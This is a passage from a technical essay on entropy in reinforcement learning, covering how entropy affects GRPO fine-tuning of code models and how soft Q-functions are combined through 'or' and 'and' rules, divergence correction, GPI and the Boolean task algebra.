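| Qwen, 3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| Qwen, 3B | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| Qwen, 3B | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek, 6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek, 6.7B | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 |
| DeepSeek, 6.7B | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 |

For Qwen, the checkpoint with the best initial score did worst. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the later result, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But initial pass@1 had a correlation of −0.75, so a low initial score predicted a good later result slightly better than high entropy did. Both quantities also change with the length of supervised training, which could affect the result in other ways. For DeepSeek, the checkpoint with the highest entropy did slightly worse than the others.

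The large gap in the Qwen results also shrank in a more thorough test after training, with 128 samples per problem. Pass@10 was 0.597 for the one-epoch checkpoint and 0.553 for the 5.8-epoch checkpoint. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint did best, at 0.643, although Aphale and Liu's entropy threshold would have flagged it as high risk. All five Qwen checkpoints scored lower on this test after GRPO than before, so entropy was predicting how much the score would fall.

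Their explanation is that GRPO runs short of groups with mixed rewards, which it needs in order to learn. If each response is correct with probability p, the chance that all eight in a group receive the same reward is

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

The share of useless groups exceeds one half when the success rate p is below 0.083. The 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint started at 0.187, which would make about 19% of groups useless. Its success rate then fell to 0.02 during training, which would make about 85% useless. DeepSeek stayed well above 0.083. The formula contains no entropy term, so a low-entropy model can still learn if it gets some answers right and others wrong.

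Other evidence suggests that more entropy isn't always better. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), checkpoints with moderate entropy did best. A checkpoint from early in supervised training had high entropy and was too uncertain, while later ones produced nearly identical outputs. *SRFT* (2025) finds that when reinforcement learning comes first, it lowers entropy and leaves the model less able to learn from later supervised training. The low entropy might cause that difficulty or only be a symptom of it.

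Aphale and Liu also tried to restore entropy directly with label smoothing, which trains a model to spread 10% of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. When they applied it to the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, initial pass@1 rose to 0.600, but the best pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214, the lowest in the study. At the initial success rate, only about 2% of groups would have lacked varied rewards, so this can't explain why training went wrong from the start. This was a single run, but it fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that a uniform bonus moves probability to nonsensical tokens. Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training. The label-smoothing run supports their claim that entropy isn't sufficient, but the DeepSeek results give little support to their claim that it is necessary.

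## Combining soft Q-functions into new policies

Fine-tuning a pretrained policy still takes practice on the new task. An agent that has already solved several tasks might skip that practice by adding their soft Q-functions, which count future entropy as well as reward. If a robot arm has learned to stack blocks and to avoid an obstacle, its designer could add the two Q-functions in the hope of getting an arm that does both. In their 2018 paper on robotic manipulation, Haarnoja and colleagues present this as an advantage of MaxEnt training that ordinary reinforcement learning typically lacks.

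Under certain conditions, the soft Q-functions for tasks A and B can be combined exactly into a policy for "do A or B". The rule for "do A and B", which Haarnoja and colleagues consider much more useful for robots, is only approximate.

### Doing one task or the other

The exact rule comes from Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009). It covers tasks with the same dynamics and the same rewards along the way, which differ only in what the agent receives where the episode ends. Suppose that every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting. Taking the exponential of the soft Bellman equation gives

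exp( V(s)/α ) = Σₐ exp( r(s, a)/α ) exp( V(s′)/α )

The log-sum-exp is now an ordinary sum, so the equation is linear in exp(V/α), which Todorov calls the desirability of a state. If the desirabilities of two tasks both solve this equation, so does any weighted sum of them. An ordinary Bellman equation isn't linear because it has a maximum instead of a sum.

Let task k pay rₖ(g) for ending in state g, and give each task a weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. The combined task pays

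r(g) = α log Σₖ wₖ exp( rₖ(g)/α )

The desirabilities now add up at the end states. Because the equation is linear, they must add up everywhere else too, and the new soft Q-function is

Q(s, a) = α log Σₖ wₖ exp( Qₖ(s, a)/α )

Suppose a state has a soft value of 3 in task A and 1 in task B, with equal weights and α = 1. Its value in the combined task is 2.43, and the best policy there follows A's policy 88% of the time and B's policy 12% of the time. Todorov combined two controllers for a simulated arm in this way, one for each of two targets. The arm's starting position determined which target it went to, but it could switch targets if pushed on the way.

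Todorov's own problems also allow random outcomes. The controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state and incurs a KL penalty for changing them from their values without control. In continuous time, this penalty becomes proportional to the square of the control signal, a standard measure of effort. So in these problems, the term that makes the equation linear is a penalty on effort, and it is part of the task for reasons unrelated to any preference for randomness.

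Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, proved the rule for entropy-regularized reinforcement learning with deterministic dynamics and extended it to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their earlier workshop paper, *Will it Blend?* (2018), shows how to make this extension by letting the temperature fall to zero. The log-sum-exp then becomes a maximum, and the highest of the ordinary Q-values is exactly optimal for the combined task, so exact "or" composition doesn't require entropy.

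The version without entropy is also closer to what most people mean by "or". Suppose one task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and the other gives 0. With equal weights, the combined reward for that goal is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.93 at α = 0.1 and 1 at zero temperature. If both tasks give 1 for a goal, the combined reward is 1 at every temperature. At α = 1, the agent would therefore prefer a goal that satisfies both tasks, though satisfying either one should be enough.

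The weights have no effect at zero temperature. In a video game with objects of different colours and shapes, van Niekerk and colleagues combined "collect the beige square" with "collect the purple circle" at a temperature of 1. Varying the weights changed how often the agent collected each object. A designer could get some of this control without entropy by subtracting a constant from all of one task's end rewards. Each episode ends only once, so this lowers that task's Q-values by the same constant, and the maximum rule still applies.

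The same experiments suggest that composing Q-functions can be an alternative to learning a multimodal policy directly. When van Niekerk and colleagues trained an agent on a task with several good targets, it acted extremely randomly if the temperature was too high and lost some of the targets if the temperature was too low. Learning one target at a time and then combining the Q-functions was far easier. They trained agents to collect purple objects and blue objects separately, then took the maximum of the two Q-functions. The resulting agent went to the nearest object of either colour without further training.

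### Doing both tasks at once

For "A and B", Haarnoja and colleagues define the combined reward as the average of the two rewards and approximate its soft Q-function by the average of the two soft Q-functions:

Q_avg(s, a) = ½ ( Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) )

The resulting policy gives each action a probability proportional to √(π₁π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the policies for the separate tasks. An action is unlikely if either policy gives it a very low probability.

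This isn't exact, because each Q-function is calculated as if the agent will go on to do what is best for that function's task. *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (2023) explains the difference from the "or" rule by showing that exact composition requires combining the values with the same function as the end-state rewards. Averages can't satisfy the soft Bellman equation in general, because the average of two log-sum-exps is usually higher than the log-sum-exp of the average.

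Suppose an action leads to a state with two further actions, after which the episode ends. Their rewards are 1 and 0 in the first task, and 0 and 1 in the second. At α = 1, the state's soft value is log(e + 1), or 1.31, in each task, so the average is also 1.31. But the agent can take only one of the actions, and each has an average reward of 0.5. The state's true soft value in the combined task is therefore 0.5 + log 2, or 1.19, so averaging overstates it by 0.12. The table shows how the error changes with temperature.

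| Temperature α | Average of the two soft values | True combined soft value | Overestimate | Divergence between the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.44 | 7.43 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 8.6 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Infinite |

The last column is the Rényi divergence of order ½, which measures how little two policies overlap:

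D(π₁, π₂) = −2 log Σₐ √( π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s) )

It is zero when the policies are identical and infinite when they have no action in common. In the example, the overestimate is exactly αD/2. For longer tasks, Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the true soft Q-function lies between Q_avg and Q_avg − C, where C adds up the disagreement at future states:

C(s, a) = γ E[ αD(s′)/2 + maxₐ′ C(s′, a′) ]

This has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation in which disagreement is the reward, so C is what an adversary would earn by steering the agent to wherever the two policies disagree most. (The paper states the result for α = 1 and prints the whole divergence in its main text, but the proof shows that half is enough.)

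Haarnoja and colleagues draw the lesson that deterministic policies are "poorly suited for composition", because their divergence is infinite unless they are identical. The table shows why this doesn't follow. The formula multiplies the divergence by the temperature, and as α goes to zero, the product settles at 0.5. In general, the overestimate at a single state without entropy is

½ max Q₁ + ½ max Q₂ − max ½( Q₁ + Q₂ )

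which is finite whenever the Q-values are. Entropy does make the average more accurate, since the overestimate in the example is about four times larger at zero temperature than at α = 1. But removing entropy leaves a larger error of the same kind, and composition still works wherever the two tasks don't conflict.

The guarantee for the combined policy's performance is also much weaker than the bound on the Q-function, because it adds C again at every state the policy visits. If two policies disagreed at every step as much as those in the example, with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, C would be about 12 and the guarantee would allow a loss of nearly 1,200. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to only 100 after discounting. Haarnoja and colleagues say the bound is probably quite loose and use it mainly to argue that composition works better when the policies are more alike.

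### Pushing a cylinder and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested the averaging rule with a simulated arm that pushed a cylinder across a table. They trained separate agents to push it to a given left–right position or to the bottom edge, then combined pairs of Q-functions to push it to a particular point. They compared soft Q-learning with two methods without an entropy term, DDPG and NAF (normalized advantage functions). DDPG learns to output the single best action, and NAF uses Q-functions that are quadratic in the action.

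The table gives the final distance from the cylinder to the goal (lower is better), with the spread the paper reports. The three goals lie 1 unit apart.

| Method | Bottom left | Bottom middle | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning, combined | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.14 |
| Soft Q-learning, trained on the goal | 0.11 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.18 ± 0.17 |
| DDPG, combined | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.10 |
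| DDPG, trained on the goal | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.06 |
| NAF, combined | 0.16 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.43 ± 0.21 |

Combining Q-functions worked at least as well as training directly on the combined task, for both soft Q-learning and DDPG. It also took very little time. The researchers trained a new policy network for each combined Q-function, but they reused the data from the original tasks. When they tried to learn the combined task from scratch on the same data, soft Q-learning didn't converge in a reasonable time.

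The results give little reason to think entropy was necessary. Combined DDPG was worse than combined soft Q-learning on two goals and better on the third, and the differences are small compared with the spread. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that even DDPG's Q-functions combined reasonably well here. This makes sense because the rule combines Q-functions, which also assign values to actions that a deterministic policy would never take. NAF did best on one goal and worst on another, so having no entropy term doesn't by itself predict how well a method's Q-functions will combine.

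The tasks were also easy to reconcile. The arm can move the cylinder both to the left and to the bottom, so the two Q-functions rarely assign high values to incompatible actions.

The team then used soft Q-learning on a real Sawyer robot arm. One policy had learned to stack Lego blocks. Another had learned to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block, without the extra reward needed for precise stacking. They ran each policy 10 times with the obstacle in place:

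| Policy | Successful stacks |
|---|---|
| Avoidance alone | 0 of 10 |
| Stacking alone | 3 of 10 |
| Combined | 10 of 10 |

The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time, while the combined policy always avoided it. This is strong evidence that adding Q-functions can work on physical hardware. However, the team didn't try combining DDPG's Q-functions on the robot, so the experiment can't show whether entropy contributed. The avoidance policy already brought the block close to the target, so the two policies conflicted little.

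### When averaging picks the wrong place

An overestimate is harmless if it is the same for every action, but not if it makes a state where the tasks conflict look better than one where they don't. Suppose the agent in the earlier example can choose at the start between the state with values of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and another state, where both actions are worth 0.75 to both tasks. This compromise is better for the combined task because it is worth 0.75 instead of 0.5.

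At α = 1, the policy from the averaged Q-function goes to the compromise 53% of the time, compared with 56% for the exact MaxEnt policy. At α = 0.1, the averaged policy goes there only 14% of the time, compared with 92% for the exact one. A low temperature leaves the overestimate large, while a high temperature makes the agent nearly indifferent. The averaged policy goes to the compromise at most about 53% of the time at any temperature.

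Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, studied tasks with this structure, which they call "tricky". They call averaging "optimistic" because it assumes that the agent can achieve the best return on both tasks at once. Their remedy is to learn the size of the error and subtract it. For equal weights, the correction satisfies

C(s, a) = −αγ E[ log Σₐ′ √( π₁(a′|s′) π₂(a′|s′) ) exp( −C(s′, a′)/α ) ]

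In the example, this gives 0.12 at α = 1, which is the whole error. The bound of Haarnoja and colleagues assumes an adversary chooses later actions, whereas this formula weights those actions by how probable they are under both policies. Hunt and colleagues prove that Q_avg − C is the exact soft Q-function for the combined reward, even when the dynamics are random.

The agent can learn C from the experience it gathered on the original tasks, but C is different for each pair of tasks and each way of weighting them. The problem gets much harder with more than two tasks. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) generalizes the correction to any function that combines the rewards. This correction is the solution to another soft Bellman equation with its own reward, so finding it exactly requires solving another reinforcement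 learning problem, which removes much of the appeal of simply adding Q-functions.

This idea doesn't require entropy either. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the true Q-function from the average gives a similar equation for the error, with maxima in place of the log-sum-exps. Entropy makes the equation simpler because it lets us write the error in terms of the two policies alone.

### Combining tasks without entropy

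Successor features offer another way to reuse what an agent has learned. Suppose the reward for each task is a weighted sum of a few measurable features φ, such as forward speed and energy use. For each policy π, the agent learns ψ, the expected discounted total of each feature after taking an action and then following π. The value of that policy on a new task with weights w is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

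The agent can therefore evaluate every old policy on a new task immediately. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) then takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. According to Hunt and colleagues, who build on a 2017 paper by Barreto and others, the resulting policy receives at least as much reward as the best of the old policies. Neither step needs an entropy term. Successor features require the agent to observe the rewards of all the base tasks during training, but divergence correction does not.

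In the example, GPI chooses the compromise every time, because both old policies would earn 0.75 after going there and 0.5 after going to the other state. But if the compromise were ten steps away, each old policy would turn back after the first step, because its own task gives a reward of 1 elsewhere. GPI would therefore compute no benefit from setting out.

Hunt and colleagues compared the methods on an 8-by-8 grid. They adapted GPI to the MaxEnt objective so that every method solved the same problem.

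| Tasks to combine | Averaging | GPI | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left, go right | Doesn't commit to a direction | Good | Optimal |
| Go left, go up | Good | Often misses the chance to do both | Optimal |
| "Tricky" tasks with a distant compromise | Poor | Poor | Optimal |

Hunt and colleagues then built tricky tasks for simulated bodies with continuous actions. For a moving point and a five-jointed arm, divergence correction reached the compromise, while averaging and GPI usually didn't. GPI also did well for a jumping ball and a four-legged robot, but its results depended noticeably on the temperature. A baseline that learned a single Q-function, with the task weighting as an extra input, solved the moving-point task but failed on the four-legged robot. Divergence correction was thus the most reliable of these methods on tasks designed to be hard for the others, though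 it takes more learning than averaging.

These methods all define the combined reward as an average or another weighted sum, which often captures "and" poorly. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 per step and ends the episode by picking up an object. It has learned "collect something blue" and "collect a square", each of which gives a reward of 1 for a suitable object and 0 for any other. Its new task is to collect a blue square.

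| Object | Steps away | Value for "blue" | Value for "square" | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Beige square | 4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Blue square | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The blue circle is the best choice for the averaged reward, so divergence correction, which would find that optimum exactly, would still choose the wrong object. Taking the minimum of the two values picks the blue square. When van Niekerk and colleagues averaged ordinary Q-functions for "blue" and "square" in their video game, the agent usually did well but behaved suboptimally near beige squares.

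An ordinary Q-function, however, records only the value of the best object for its task, not the values in this table. The two Q-functions would give 0.7 for the best blue object and 0.6 for the best square, but not where to find an object that is both. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the lower of two ordinary Q-values is an upper limit on the value of doing both. This limit holds without entropy, but it doesn't help much here because it is 0.6 and the true value is 0.1.

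Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by learning a separate value for every goal. The agent gets a large penalty if it ends the episode at a goal other than the one it is pursuing, so it learns to reach all of them, including goals that its task doesn't reward. Taking the maximum of these values gives "or", taking the minimum gives "and", and a subtraction gives "not". The composition is exact and has no entropy term, but it assumes deterministic dynamics and tasks that differ only in their end rewards, much as van Niekerk's "or" rule does. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that it stays close to optimal when they relax these assumptions.

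In a grid with 40 goals, the agent had to learn only 7 base tasks, compared with 40 for a method that could express only "or". Learning the extended values takes more experience per task, so it makes sense mainly for an agent that will face many combinations of tasks.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, reduce the number further. With deterministic dynamics and two possible end rewards, the agent needs only two extended Q-functions, one for the task where every goal is desired and one for the task where none is. For any other task, it looks up each desired goal in the first and each unwanted goal in the second. In their experiments, learning more base tasks didn't improve performance.

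They also give a counterexample for random dynamics. When an agent can't be sure which goal it will reach, the best route to one goal may depend on which other goals are acceptable. In the worst case, every set of acceptable goals needs its own policy, so 40 goals would require about a trillion policies.

### Reuse as a reason for entropy

Entropy can help combine Q-functions even if the designer removes the randomness afterwards. In the compromise example, suppose the agent averages its Q-functions at α = 1 and then always takes the more probable action. It goes to the compromise every time and earns 0.75, the best possible return. This works at any temperature above about 0.41. Below that, the overestimate is large enough to make the agent choose the wrong state. Entropy is a means here, and the designer needs it only while training the Q-functions for the separate tasks.

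The example is favourable because both states offer two equally acceptable actions. If the compromise required one particular action, a MaxEnt agent at α = 1 would prefer the other state, which allows more entropy, even with a perfect correction. Raising the temperature to make Q-functions easier to combine can therefore change which combined behaviour is best.

Other methods combine old solutions well without entropy. The maximum rule handles "or" exactly, and the Boolean task algebra also handles "and" and "not" under similar conditions. For weighted sums of rewards, GPI guarantees a return at least as high as the best old policy's, and DDPG's Q-functions combined about as well as soft ones in the pushing experiment. Soft Q-functions are still convenient because a designer can average them without learning a value for each goal or recording every reward feature. The error is also smaller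 than it would be without entropy.

That convenience matters only to a designer who expects to combine tasks. If the Sawyer arm were only ever going to stack blocks, the option of adding an avoidance policy later would be no reason to reward it for stacking them randomly. If the arm must also avoid obstacles, the combined task still consists of stacking and avoiding. Entropy makes it easier to build a policy for that task from existing ones, but this is no reason to count entropy among the aims of either task or their combination.
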